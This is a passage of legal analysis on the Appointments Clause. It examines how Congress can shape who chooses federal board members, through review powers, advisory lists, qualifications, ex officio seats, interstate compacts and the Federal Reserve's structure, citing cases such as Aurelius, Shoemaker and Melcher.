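Courts might hold that a board member is an inferior officer if a superior has full power either to remove the member or to review the member's decisions. Or they might add up partial powers of both kinds. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the present justices would probably prefer the first test, because they tend to be formalist about administrative law. The second fits *Edmond* better, since the reviewing court there could reverse the judges only within limits. The justices avoided the question in *Braidwood*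 by finding that the Secretary had both powers.

An older dispute about trains shows why the gap matters. In 2008 Congress told the Federal Railroad Administration and Amtrak, the national passenger railway, to write standards for passenger trains together. The standards covered matters such as punctuality, and could expose freight railways that delayed Amtrak's trains to investigation. If the two could not agree, either could ask the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, to appoint an arbitrator whose decision would bind both.

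The freight railways sued, and all three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel sided with them. Judge Janice Rogers Brown (2016), in *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation*, wrote that the arbitrator was an officer because the arbitrator's final decision could change the industry's obligations. The Surface Transportation Board was a department, so it could have appointed an inferior officer. But the law gave nobody the power to review the arbitrator's decision, so Brown concluded that the arbitrator was a principal officer, whom only the President could appoint, with the Senate's consent.

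The government replied that the job was too small to require Senate confirmation, since the arbitrator would settle one disagreement about train standards and leave. Brown admitted that the requirement seemed odd for such a "banal" post, but she thought the government had confused how much authority an officer has with who supervises the officer. It also didn't matter that Amtrak and the railroad administration had settled their differences without an arbitrator, because the possibility of a binding decision had still given them a reason to compromise.

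*Braidwood* gives the government a better argument than it had in 2016. The Surface Transportation Board appointed the arbitrator, so under the ordinary rule it could presumably have dismissed the arbitrator at will. Brown did not discuss this. But the argument would probably fail if the arbitrator's decision took effect before anyone could respond.

In *Braidwood*, the Secretary had at least a year to replace the panel's members and have the new members withdraw a recommendation. Dismissing an arbitrator after a binding decision would not undo that decision.

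The D.C. Circuit later removed the arbitration clause and left the rest of the law in force. According to Justia's *Association of American Railroads v. DOT* (2018), the judges reasoned that without an arbitrator, Amtrak could no longer impose standards that the Federal Railroad Administration opposed.

### How one clause changes a member's status

Suppose Congress creates a five-member panel in the Department of Transportation to license new pipelines. The Secretary appoints the members for five-year terms and may dismiss them only for neglect of duty or misconduct. The panel holds a hearing on each application and grants or refuses a licence. Under the statute, the panel's decision is final, subject to review in the federal courts.

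The members of this panel are like the patent judges before the Supreme Court intervened. The Secretary cannot control them by threatening dismissal, and no executive official can reverse their decisions. Court review does not solve the problem, because judges are outside the executive branch. The Secretary's appointments are therefore invalid.

If the last sentence were instead "The Secretary may review any decision of the panel and may affirm, change or reverse it before it takes effect," the members would keep the same duties, terms and protection from dismissal. But they would now very probably be inferior officers, even if the Secretary never reversed a decision, and the Secretary could appoint them.

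Small changes to the new clause could bring the problem back. If the Secretary could review a decision only when the panel asked, the panel could keep the final word by not asking. If the Secretary had to accept any decision that some evidence supported, the review would resemble the limited review in *Edmond*. But a superior could dismiss the judges in *Edmond* at will, so limited review would be riskier if the panel's members were protected from dismissal. A clause that let the Secretary overturn refusals only after a long delay would also be riskier, since an applicant might have abandoned the project by then.

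The example also works best for a panel that decides individual cases. When Kavanaugh wrote in *Braidwood* that review could be enough without at-will dismissal, he was discussing officers who act like judges. Members of a panel that wrote general rules would be more likely to count as inferior officers if the Secretary could both review the panel's rules and dismiss its members.

### Final authority or a wider choice of appointers

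Congress can therefore let a court or a department head choose the board's members only if a Senate-confirmed official can control what the members do, in most cases by overruling them. If Congress gives the board the final word, the President must nominate every member and the Senate must confirm them.

This makes selection by judges a much weaker check on the President. Judges might choose board members whom the President would never have nominated, but a cabinet secretary nominated by the President could reverse the members' decisions. If the secretary refused to do so, the President could replace the secretary.

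Such a board could still have some influence, because its members would hear the evidence first and reach their own conclusion, and a superior who disagreed would have to overrule them. The majority in *Arthrex* valued this arrangement because it produced a "transparent decision for which a politically accountable officer must take responsibility," as the Supreme Court recalled in *Braidwood*. Congress could strengthen the board's influence by requiring the superior to publish reasons. That would probably be lawful, since the superior could still reach any result. But publicity restrains only officials who fear criticism, and it does little when the board's work is secret.

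Congress could also divide the work between two bodies. A small Senate-confirmed commission could make the final decisions and, as the head of a department, appoint a larger technical board to hold hearings and propose decisions. The technical board would add expertise and a separate review, but the commission could reject any of its proposals.

Mixing principal and inferior officers on one board is much harder. The Director of the patent office already sat on the Patent Trial and Appeal Board with the judges he supervised, but one vote among several did not give him the control that the Court required. For the same reason, having a few Senate-confirmed members on a board would not make the other members inferior officers. The Senate-confirmed members would need the power to overrule the whole board, which would make the other members' votes advisory. The example board has nine equal votes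 and nobody above it, so neither judges nor department heads could appoint any of its members.

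## Limits on whom the President may choose: lists, qualifications and ex officio seats

If a board's decisions are final, the President must nominate its members, but others can still influence the choice. Congress can have someone suggest names, restrict who is eligible, or give a seat to whoever holds another office, and senators can withhold their consent. Whether these methods are legal depends mostly on how much choice they leave the President.

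### Advisory lists and the Comptroller General

When the Supreme Court ruled against the airports review board in 1991, it distinguished that board's binding lists from two advisory ones. The Judicial Conference provides one for the judges' seats on the Sentencing Commission, and a congressional commission provides the other for Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Justia notes that the Court has heard cases about both offices but has never ruled on either list. A challenge to a purely advisory list would probably fail, because the President can ignore the list.

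A commission advises the President on whom to choose as Comptroller General, the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Under a 1980 law, the commission forms when the post falls vacant and has ten members, who are congressional leaders from both parties and the senior members of two oversight committees. It must recommend at least three people, and the President may ask for more names, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Selecting the Next Comptroller General*.

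Krawzak (2026), in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*, describes the earlier searches. In 1981 the commission recommended eight people, and President Ronald Reagan chose one of them, Charles Bowsher. When Bowsher's term ended in 1996, the commission could not agree, so Republicans and Democrats each sent President Bill Clinton a list. Clinton had his own list and nominated David Walker, who was on all three. The Senate confirmed Walker more than two years after Bowsher left.

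After Walker resigned in 2008, the commission interviewed about 20 candidates, and the search also ended in rival lists. But three names appeared on both, according to Roll Call's *Republicans Send White House Their Own List for GAO Head* (2010). Every President who had made a nomination under this process chose someone the commission had recommended, according to *The changing of GAO's guard*, an explainer from the government watchdog group CREW.

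That custom ended in November 2026. The post had been vacant since Gene Dodaro finished his 15-year term in December 2025, leaving Orice Brown as acting head. GAO's *Orice W. Brown Biography* (2026) said she would serve until the Senate confirmed a successor "from a list of candidates proposed by the Congress." But the commission never met. Republican staff on the Senate committee handling the nomination asked some Democratic offices for suggestions on a Wednesday afternoon and gave them until 8 a.m. the next day. The following Monday, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office.

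GAO has repeatedly accused the administration of illegally withholding money that Congress had approved, so the nomination would put one of the President's budget officials in charge of an agency that polices his budget decisions. A Senate committee aide told Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*, that the nomination had bypassed the bipartisan process. Senator Rand Paul, the committee's Republican chairman, replied that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and could submit a list, as each party had done last time. The parties did send separate lists in 2010, but only after the commission had spent about a year looking for candidates together.

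The committee approved Ueland on December 1, and the nomination went to the full Senate.

It is not clear that skipping the commission broke the law in a way a court would correct. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Bowsher* described the President as nominating from the list, and GAO's account is similar. But under the statute, the commission's role is only "to recommend individuals to the President." The statute does not expressly require him to choose one of them, or even to wait for the recommendations. If the list is advisory, the main risk in ignoring it is that senators may vote against the nominee.

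A President can also take advice that no law requires. The White House's *President Biden Announces Key Appointments to Boards and Commissions* (2024) lists appointees to bodies that, by statute or "longstanding practice", include candidates recommended by Republican leaders in Congress. Such a custom raises no constitutional problem, but Presidents can stop following it at any time.

### The Puerto Rico oversight board

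Congress used a stronger kind of list when it created the Financial Oversight and Management Board for Puerto Rico in 2016. The island's public debt had grown from $39.2 billion in 2005 to $71 billion in 2016. Its government could not pay the debt, and it could not use the ordinary bankruptcy procedure for local governments. The new law, PROMESA, gave Puerto Rico access to a form of bankruptcy and put the board in charge of the process. The board can file for bankruptcy on the island's behalf, change its budget, stop some of its laws from taking effect and demand evidence from officials and creditors.

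The President appoints the seven voting members. The U.S. Code's *Financial Oversight and Management Board* sets out where the names come from:

| Seats | Who submits the list | Minimum number of names |
|---|---|---|
| One, for someone who lives or mainly works in the territory | Speaker of the House | Three |
| One | Speaker of the House, on a separate list | Three |
| Two | Senate majority leader | Four |
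| One | House minority leader | Three |
| One | Senate minority leader | Three |
| One | Nobody, because the President chooses freely | None |

The Governor of Puerto Rico also sits on the board ex officio, without a vote. Appointed members need expertise in a field such as finance, management or law, and they cannot be current officials of the territory's government. They serve three-year terms without pay, and the statute lets the President remove them only for cause.

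The lists are not strictly binding. If the President dislikes every name, the leader who sent them may add more. The President may also appoint someone who is on no list, but only with the Senate's consent. Congress encouraged the President to use the lists by letting people on them start work without a Senate vote. But if any seat was still empty on September 1, 2016, the President had to fill it from the list within two weeks. President Obama appointed all seven members on August 31.

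These lists let Obama choose among individuals, but not change how many members each party's leaders had suggested. With lists of the minimum length, he could have filled the six seats in 486 ways. Republicans led both houses, so whichever names he chose, Republican leaders would have suggested four of the members and Democratic leaders two. He still had more freedom than the airport directors.

### Why Aurelius upheld the appointments

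Creditors who disliked the board's handling of the debt argued that its members were officers of the United States and needed Senate confirmation. The trial court disagreed, but a federal appeals court ruled for the creditors in 2019. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Financial Oversight and Management Board for Puerto Rico v. Aurelius Investment, LLC* (2020). Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for seven justices, and Justices Thomas and Sotomayor agreed only with the result.

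Breyer held that the Appointments Clause covers every officer of the United States, including those who work in Puerto Rico or on matters related to it. But he found that the board's members were not such officers, because their duties were primarily local.

Breyer relied on two parts of the Constitution that let Congress govern places that are not states, one for the District of Columbia and one for the territories. Congress uses these powers to make local law and create local governments, and for more than two centuries it has let voters or local executives choose many of the officials. Nobody had supposed that a territorial legislator became a federal officer because Congress had created the legislature. Breyer concluded that the Appointments Clause does not cover an official whose powers come from these provisions and whose duties are primarily local.

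The board met this description. Congress had placed it inside Puerto Rico's government and said it was not a federal agency. Breyer also looked at what the board did. He found that its subpoenas depended on Puerto Rican law, that supervising the island's budget was plainly local work, and that in the bankruptcy the board acted for Puerto Rico, as any debtor's representative would.

The creditors pointed to the "significant authority" test from *Buckley* and *Lucia*. Breyer answered that those cases were about how important an official's duties were when everyone agreed that the duties were federal, and that they did not help to separate federal duties from local ones. He found a rough parallel in two older cases about judges in Washington, D.C. In 1933 the justices held that judges on certain courts there had the protections of federal judges. Forty years later, after Congress had reorganised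 the city's courts, they held that judges who dealt mainly with local matters did not have those protections.

Because the members were local officials, the Clause did not restrict how they were chosen, and the Court never had to decide whether the lists were lawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Puerto Rico’s Financial Oversight and Management Board* (2020) interprets the decision as confirming that Congress can create territorial offices without Senate confirmation if their holders do primarily local work. A board overseeing a national AGI project would have national duties wherever it was located, so *Aurelius* would not protect the lists used to choose its members.

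If Congress copied the Puerto Rico scheme for a federal regulator whose members were principal officers, any appointment made without the Senate would be invalid, with or without the lists. If the members were inferior officers, Congress could leave the Senate out, but a challenger could argue that a President confined to other people's lists is not appointing "alone", as the Clause requires. The government could reply that the President was always free to name anyone with the Senate's consent. That reply is stronger than any available to the airports authority, whose directors could never go outside the leaders' lists, but no court has ruled on it.

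The lists did influence who served. In 2024 President Biden announced that he would appoint two people to the Puerto Rico board whom Republican leaders had recommended. That influence may not last. President Trump tried to dismiss members of the board in 2025, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports, citing media accounts, that four of them owed their seats to Democratic leaders. The dismissals were an attempt to cancel the say that Congress had given the opposition in filling the seats.

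### Qualifications, from useful expertise to a single name

Congress can also define who is eligible. Justia lists laws that required appointees to have a certain citizenship, residence, profession, age, experience or "sound habits", and others that reserved posts for a political party, an industry or a region. This power comes with the power to create the office. If Congress can create the post of chief engineer at a new agency, it can presumably require the appointee to be an engineer.

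The usual statement of the limit comes from *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about dismissal. President Woodrow Wilson had fired a postmaster without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft held that Congress could not restrict dismissal in this way. He accepted that it could set "reasonable and relevant" qualifications for appointment, but not ones so narrow that they were "in effect legislative designation", meaning that Congress had effectively picked the person.

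Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, describing at length statutes that had limited the President's choice, in some cases to a few people whom others had named. He argued that if Congress could limit appointments so heavily, it could also limit dismissals. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave a simpler argument. Congress had created the postmaster's office and could abolish it the next day, so he thought it could also set the terms on which someone held it.

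Taft and the dissenters therefore agreed that Congress may set qualifications, but disagreed about how far these can narrow the President's choice. The statutes Brandeis cited show that Congress had often narrowed it a great deal. They are weaker evidence that Congress had the power to do so, because hardly anyone had challenged them in court. Taft's limit is also weak, because the Court did not need it to decide the case and he did not explain how to tell a narrow qualification from a designation.

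Presidents have long objected to such limits. In 1822 James Monroe told Congress that it could not stop him from choosing freely "from the whole body of his fellow-citizens" for newly created posts. Justia calls the statement ambiguous. Taken literally, it would rule out even a requirement that the Attorney General be a lawyer. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress required the head of the federal disaster agency to have emergency management experience and at least five years in executive posts. President George W. Bush signed the law in 2006 but objected in his signing statement that the rule excluded many of the best-qualified people.

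Justice Anthony Kennedy gave the presidential view its clearest judicial support in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989). The question was whether an open-meetings law applied to a bar association committee that advised Presidents on possible judges. Kennedy argued that when the Constitution's text gives a power to one branch, as it gives the President the power to nominate, courts should not weigh that power against Congress's reasons for interfering, because "the balance" between the branches "already has been struck by the Constitution itself." On that view, even a reasonable qualification is suspect. But Kennedy wrote only a concurrence, and many federal statutes still contain qualifications of the kind Taft approved.

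Qualifications can be so narrow that Congress in effect chooses the appointee. For a board that licenses nuclear reactors, a rule that one member must have ten years' experience in reactor engineering leaves thousands of candidates and plainly relates to the work. If that member must also live in Idaho and have worked at a named laboratory, perhaps a few dozen candidates remain. If the member must have directed that laboratory between 2015 and 2020, there may be only one.

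A court would probably ask both how many people qualify and whether Congress controls who they are. A rule that members must be former chairs of a House committee might leave twenty candidates, all of whom owed that position to their colleagues in Congress. A rule that members must have won a Nobel Prize in physics might leave just as few, but Congress plays no part in awarding the prize. The first rule looks much more like the airports scheme.

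### What party limits can do

Many commissions have a rule that no more than a bare majority of members may belong to one party. The rebuilt Federal Election Commission has a similar limit of three members out of six, though most commissions have an odd number of seats. Such rules exclude roughly half the politically active population from some vacancies, but they leave millions of people eligible and do not let Congress choose among them.

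The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether party limits are valid. The National Rifle Association challenged the FEC's limit in the 1993 case about the commission's non-voting members, but the D.C. Circuit declined to decide the question. It could not tell whether the statute had changed any President's choice, since a President might have nominated members of both parties anyway to please the Senate. The same problem would arise in a challenge to nearly any party limit. *Trump v. Slaughter* did not concern these limits, but its emphasis on the President's control of subordinates makes them look somewhat more vulnerable.

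Even a valid party limit only caps the seats one party may hold, without guaranteeing any to the other. If a nine-member board may have at most five Republicans, a Republican President can appoint five and leave the other four seats empty, and the board will still have a quorum for ordinary business unless its statute requires more members to be present. The President can also fill the remaining seats with independents or with members of the other party who share his views. Congress could set the quorum high enough that the board cannot act without members from both sides, but a President who wanted the board to do nothing could then stop nominating members.

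### Duties added to an existing office

Congress can give a seat to the holder of an existing office instead of setting qualifications for the seat. If the Secretary of Energy sits on a board ex officio, the President and the Senate have already approved the Secretary, and nobody makes a new appointment.

The leading case on ex officio seats is *Shoemaker v. United States* (1893). Congress had set up a commission to buy land for Rock Creek Park in Washington. The President appointed three members with the Senate's consent, and the statute gave the other two seats to the Army's Chief of Engineers and the engineer officer who helped govern the city. Landowners argued that Congress had appointed those two itself. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Congress may add to the duties of an existing office without requiring its holder to be nominated again. It also observed that laying out a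 park was not far removed from what the two engineers already did.

Lawyers call this second point the germaneness requirement. It keeps Congress from effectively appointing someone by adding unrelated duties to an office that person already holds. For example, if Congress wanted a particular general to regulate banks, it could not safely give that power to the general's office.

*Weiss v. United States* (1994) showed that the germaneness requirement matters when Congress singles out an officer for new duties. Two marines argued that the military judges in their cases needed a separate appointment as judges. The judges were already commissioned officers, whom the President had nominated and the Senate had confirmed, and the senior lawyer of their service had assigned them to the bench. The justices held that they needed no second appointment. A great many officers were eligible, so there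 was little reason to suspect Congress of trying to choose the judges itself. The work was also germane to their existing office, because every military officer has some part in keeping discipline.

The same reasoning does not help someone who holds no suitable office already. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the General Counsel's original assignments of civilians to the Coast Guard court, the same court later at issue in *Edmond*, were invalid because the civilians had no earlier appointment that the new duties could be added to.

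Ex officio seats are therefore among the safest ways to shape a federal board. Congress can use them to ensure that the departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce are all represented, and that no President gives every seat to White House staff. Cabinet secretaries bring their departments' knowledge and interests to the board, but the President can dismiss them at will, even all at once.

### Why legislators cannot take the seats

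Congress might prefer to reserve board seats for holders of its own posts, such as the chairs of the two intelligence committees. Two clauses in Article I are obstacles to this, in addition to the separation-of-powers rule in the airports cases.

The Incompatibility Clause, which Justice White invoked in his airports dissent, requires a senator who joins a board with executive power to leave the Senate. The framers had seen British ministers secure votes in Parliament by giving its members paid posts, and they wanted to keep Presidents from doing the same.

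The Ineligibility Clause bars members of Congress from any federal civil office that was created, or whose pay was raised, during the term for which they were elected. The bar lasts until that term ends, even if they resign. If Congress created a board in March 2027, a senator whose term began that January could not join it until January 2033, and a representative elected on the same day could not join until January 2029. Congress has sometimes cut a cabinet salary back to its old level so that a senator could take the post. That would not work for a new office, because Congress cannot change when the office was created.

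These clauses may be hard to enforce. In 1974 the Supreme Court refused to decide whether members of Congress were breaking the Incompatibility Clause by serving as reserve officers, because the citizens who sued had suffered no particular injury. If a board ordered a company to stop its work, the company would have a much better claim to be heard.

### The Chief Justice on the first boards

No similar clause keeps judges out of executive posts, and the earliest Congresses put the Chief Justice on two boards. In 1790 Congress created the Sinking Fund Commission to buy back government debt. Its members were the Vice President, the Chief Justice, the Secretaries of State and the Treasury, and the Attorney General. Under a 1792 law, the Chief Justice and several executive officials inspected the new national Mint's coins.

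These boards are weaker precedents for sharing power between branches than they first appear. Neither Congress nor the courts selected the first Chief Justice, John Jay, for the work. President Washington nominated him as Chief Justice, the Senate confirmed him, and the statutes gave duties to whoever held that office. Jay could not lose his judgeship for disagreeing with Washington about the debt, but officials whom the President could dismiss at will formed the majority on both boards. In 2026 the Supreme Court said that the President could have removed even the Chief Justice from a board, though not from the bench.

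The germaneness requirement would also make these boards hard to copy, because inspecting coins or buying government bonds has little to do with judging cases. Nobody tested the early statutes in court. Modern Congresses have mostly limited the Chief Justice to seats on ceremonial or cultural bodies, such as the board of the Smithsonian Institution, the national museum network.

### What senators can obtain for their votes

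The Senate's consent is the only check on the President's choice whose validity is undisputed. The Supreme Court explained in *Aurelius* that the framers both concentrated and distributed the appointment power by letting the President alone nominate and giving the Senate's many members a veto. Hamilton called this veto "an excellent check upon a spirit of favoritism in the President".

Senators can use their power over confirmations to get things that a statute could not require without legal risk. They can insist that the President pair his own candidate with one from the other party's list, and refuse to confirm either alone. They can also hold up unrelated nominees until an agency hands over documents. No court would stop them, because a senator may vote against a nominee for almost any reason.

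Ueland's nomination shows how this works when the President's own party controls the chamber. The Senate had confirmed Ueland to the budget office by 52 votes to 45, along party lines. *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026) reports that two Republicans expressed doubts when Trump nominated him to lead GAO. A spokesman for John Curtis of Utah said Curtis was concerned that the choice was too partisan for such a long and independent appointment. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was about to retire, wanted the Senate to consider Ueland individually. *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation* (Heckman, 2026) reports that by December 1 Tillis was blocking Ueland's inclusion in a single vote on a group of nominees. This delayed the nomination and subjected it to a separate vote, but it did not bring back the commission's list.

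Timing affects this leverage too. In a post opposing the nomination, *A Senate committee just advanced Russ Vought's deputy to be budget watchdog*, Lindgrensavage (2026) points out that the White House began its push only after Democrats had won the midterm elections. A vote before the new Congress met in January would let the outgoing Senate fill the office for 15 years. Congress could make such a rush harder by staggering a board's terms, so that no single Senate decides on most of the seats.

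Senators can also ask a nominee for promises, though they cannot enforce them afterwards. In 1973 the Senate would not confirm Elliot Richardson as Attorney General until he agreed to appoint a special prosecutor for Watergate and protect that prosecutor's independence. When Nixon ordered him to fire the prosecutor that October, Richardson kept his word and resigned, and so did his deputy. The next official in line, who had made the Senate no such promise, carried out the order that evening.

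## Boards placed outside the federal executive: states, the Federal Reserve and private bodies

State governors, commercial bankers and the head of Congress's audit office all choose people who do important public work, although the Appointments Clause does not let them appoint federal officers. Congress has allowed this by placing some bodies outside the ordinary executive branch, under agreements between states, within the central bank or as private corporations. Such arrangements are legally safest for bodies that run airports or pay for research, and become less safe as a body wields more federal authority.

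### The airports authority's directors

An interstate compact is an agreement between states. The Constitution requires Congress's consent to compacts that could increase the states' power at the federal government's expense. States use compacts to run transport systems and manage shared rivers and fisheries, and they usually choose the people in charge.

Virginia and the District of Columbia created the Washington airports authority by compact in 1985. The courts struck down its Board of Review, through which members of Congress could block decisions, but the board of directors that runs the airports has survived every challenge. An earlier text of the U.S. Code's *49 USC 49106* gives the 13-member version of this board, and the Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority lists the current one:

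| Who appoints | Original board | After the 1996 law | Current board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor of Virginia | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Mayor of the District of Columbia | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Governor of Maryland | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| President, with the Senate's consent | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 13 | 17 |

The directors hold real power. They issue bonds, charge airlines and passengers, and can take private land under a power granted by Virginia. In 2006 Virginia agreed to give the authority the toll road to Dulles, so that the tolls could help pay for a metro line to the airport.

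Drivers who objected to paying for the metro line sued the Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority. They argued that the authority was a federal body, so the Appointments Clause applied to its directors. The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument in *Kerpen v. Metro. Wash. Airports Auth.* (2018). It applied the test from *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), under which a body is part of the federal government if the government created it by a special law to pursue federal goals and federal appointees permanently control it.

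The authority failed both parts. Virginia and the District had created it through their own laws, and Congress had only consented to it and set conditions for leasing the airports. The President's three appointees could influence the other fourteen directors but not control them. The judges also saw nothing inherently federal about running a commercial airport, since National and Dulles were the only major commercial airports the federal government had ever operated.

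The drivers pointed out that the Supreme Court had relied on the federal government's strong interest in these airports when it struck down the Board of Review in 1991. The Fourth Circuit replied that the government has an interest in many things. The two rulings are consistent because, although Congress also set the size of the board of directors and specified who appoints its members, it filled only the Board of Review with members of Congress.

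Schaerr, Jaffe and colleagues (2019), the drivers' lawyers, told the Supreme Court that the Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority answered to neither the federal government nor elected officials in Virginia or the District. This overstates the problem, since elected officials appoint the directors and the two legislatures can together amend the compact. But no single government appoints a majority, so voters would struggle to know whom to blame for a toll increase. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Kerpen v. Metro. Wash. Airports Auth.* (2019).

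The directors can therefore exercise coercive power, but only because it comes from the states. In an earlier case about the same tolls, the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* defended the authority but warned in a footnote that, if the authority were a federal body, its structure would prevent it from performing any function that the President must control. So if Congress gave the directors the power to license pilots nationwide, the compact would probably not save their appointments.

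### A state-appointed council with power over a federal agency

The Bonneville Power Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, sells electricity from federal dams in the Pacific Northwest. By the 1970s it was struggling to meet demand. In 1980 Congress let it buy power from new sources, but gave the region's states a say in its planning through a council that writes a regional energy plan. The governors of Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Montana each appoint two members of the council.

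Congress gave this council several powers over Bonneville:

- Bonneville's decisions about acquiring power must be consistent with the council's plan, although Bonneville's head judges whether they are.
- If the council finds that a major purchase conflicts with the plan, Bonneville can go ahead only if it finds the purchase necessary and Congress specifically authorizes the spending.
- Bonneville needs the council's approval to exceed a legal limit on sales to certain industrial customers.
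- The council can recommend a surcharge on customers in areas that save too little energy, but Bonneville decides whether to impose it.

Builders sued over one of the council's mildest actions, a set of model standards for heating new homes efficiently. Adoption was voluntary, though an area that ignored the standards risked a surcharge. The builders argued that states could not appoint the council's members, because the members had significant authority over a federal agency.

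In *Seattle Master Builders Association v. Pacific Northwest Electric Power* (1986), the Ninth Circuit upheld the council by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the members were not officers under *Buckley*'s definition because they did not act "pursuant to laws of the United States", since state law provided for their appointment and pay and ultimately gave them their authority. It added that the Appointments Clause protects the President against Congress, which could neither appoint nor remove these members. It also feared that the builders' theory would outlaw nearly all compacts, because most affect federal activities and have state-appointed members.

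Judge Robert Beezer dissented because he thought a compact needed a state purpose, such as coordinating the four states' own energy policies, whereas this council existed to guide a federal agency. The council could start work once three states joined, and it would still have planned for the fourth. Bonneville also served parts of four other states, which had no seats. Beezer accepted that Congress could perhaps hand regional power supply entirely to the states. But he thought Congress could not keep the job in a federal agency and let state appointees control that agency.

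The majority replied, in effect, that federal agencies often have to obey state rules. Federal water projects, for example, must follow state water law. Beezer distinguished those laws because states do not pass them solely to regulate a federal agency.

Even the federal government would not defend all of the majority's reasoning. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* urged the Supreme Court to leave the ruling alone, but only because the model standards were advisory. It said the council's other powers raised "novel and difficult constitutional questions." It also noted that the Constitutional Convention had rejected a proposal to let Congress give state governors the power to appoint federal officers. Gouverneur Morris had objected that states could then tell federal officials, "You shall be viceroys but we will be viceroys over you."

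Congress had seen the problem too. When Representative Edward Markey proposed making the surcharge mandatory whenever the council recommended it, Representative John Dingell objected that a state body could not constitutionally give a federal agency such an order. The House rejected the amendment. The law also provided that the Secretary of Energy would appoint the members if the courts struck down appointment by governors. Members appointed by the Secretary would have exactly the same powers, which makes it hard to believe that those powers come from the states.

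The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1987. The Ninth Circuit's result was probably right for the advisory standards, but Beezer had the better argument about the power to block purchases, because only a federal statute could bind Bonneville to the decisions of members appointed under state law. The 1991 airports decision also weakened the majority's position, because the Supreme Court held that a body's state origins did not settle whether its power was federal.

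Some courts have nonetheless continued to rely on the Ninth Circuit's ruling. Landowners challenged another compact body, the Columbia River Gorge Commission, under the Appointments Clause in a case reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter (1990). A trial judge in the airports litigation later cited both cases for the rule that the President need not appoint every member of a compact commission. That rule is sound for ordinary compacts, but the example board would exist to control a federal project, so having governors choose its members would raise Beezer's objection directly.

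### How regional bank presidents get a vote on interest rates

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks. The President nominates the seven governors and the Senate confirms them, but commercial banks own the Reserve Banks. All seven governors and five of the Reserve Bank presidents vote on the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rate policy.

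The Office of Legal Counsel's *Appointment and Removal of Federal Reserve Bank Members* (2019) explains how a bank president reaches the committee:

1. Commercial banks in the region elect six of their Reserve Bank's nine directors, and the Board of Governors appoints the other three.
2. The three appointed directors and three of the elected ones choose the bank's president for a five-year term.
3. The Board of Governors approves or rejects their choice.
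4. New York's president always sits on the committee. The other eleven banks form four groups, and the directors in each group choose one president to vote for a year, usually by rotation.

A bank's first vice president is also eligible for the committee, but presidents typically serve.

The five presidents are a minority of the twelve members, but if all five agree, they need only two of the seven governors to form a majority.

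The committee acts mainly by ordering the New York bank to buy or sell government securities. Buying them gives commercial banks more money to lend, which lowers interest rates, and selling them does the opposite. These decisions affect almost everyone who borrows or saves, but they do not require the public to do anything. The committee's regulations bind the Reserve Banks.

The Board of Governors, whose members are all confirmed by the Senate, holds most of the Federal Reserve's coercive powers, such as setting capital requirements for large banks. Bamzai and Nielson (2025) make a similar distinction in their work on dismissal. They treat fines, enforcement actions and consumer-protection rules as executive power, but argue that Congress can use private bank operations to influence monetary policy.

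### The lawsuits of the 1980s

Three lawsuits in that decade challenged the presidents' votes. The US District Court for the District of Columbia decided the third, *Melcher v. Federal Open Market Committee* (1986), and recounted the first two in its opinion.

Senator Donald Riegle of Michigan argued that the Senate should have had the chance to confirm the bank presidents. In 1981 the D.C. Circuit accepted that he had suffered a legal injury but dismissed his case. It thought a senator should try to persuade Congress to change the law before going to court, especially since a private investor could probably sue instead.

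Private investors and businesses then sued, complaining of high interest rates. In 1985 the D.C. Circuit dismissed their case too, because they could not show that members chosen another way would have set lower rates and so could not trace their losses to the appointments.

Senator John Melcher of Montana brought the third case. Judge Harold Greene saw that nobody could ever challenge the committee if he applied both earlier rulings mechanically, so he decided to consider the merits.

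The government argued that the presidents were inferior officers whom the Board of Governors had effectively appointed. Greene disagreed, because he thought calling members of such a powerful committee "inferior" would distort language. He also stressed that private banks chose the presidents and that nothing in the law let the governors tell the presidents how to vote. In his view, the governors could dismiss a president for misconduct but not for a disagreement about policy.

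Greene concluded that the presidents were private individuals, not officers, and held that private individuals could help set monetary policy. He relied mainly on history. Private shareholders chose most of the directors of the First Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791, and 20 of the 25 directors of the Second. The Reserve Banks set up their own committee in 1922 to coordinate their trading, and in 1933 Congress created an official committee made up only of the banks' representatives. The present mix of governors and bank representatives dates from 1935, when Congress compromised between legislators who wanted to give the governors full control and others who wanted to leave the banks in charge.

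Greene limited his ruling to work that private people had long done. He did not decide whether Congress could give them "the decisive voice", and he accepted that some tasks might be too governmental for them to do at all. The D.C. Circuit affirmed his judgment on other grounds in 1987, so his views on the Clause remain those of one trial judge.

His historical argument is better than his argument about officers. If the Clause didn't cover someone because a private bank chose him, Congress could avoid the Clause by giving appointments to people the Clause doesn't allow to make them. But private participation in central banking is as old as the Constitution, and few other kinds of regulation have such a history.

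### The Justice Department's theory

A 2018 House bill would have given all twelve bank presidents a vote, letting them outnumber the seven governors. The bill did not become law, but it led the Office of Legal Counsel to examine the committee's structure. The Office defended the presidents' appointments on grounds that Greene had rejected.

It first concluded that the presidents are officers when they sit on the committee, because they help set national policy under a federal statute and their seats continue after each one-year term. The governors' ability to outvote them did not matter, because by that test no single member of any board would be an officer.

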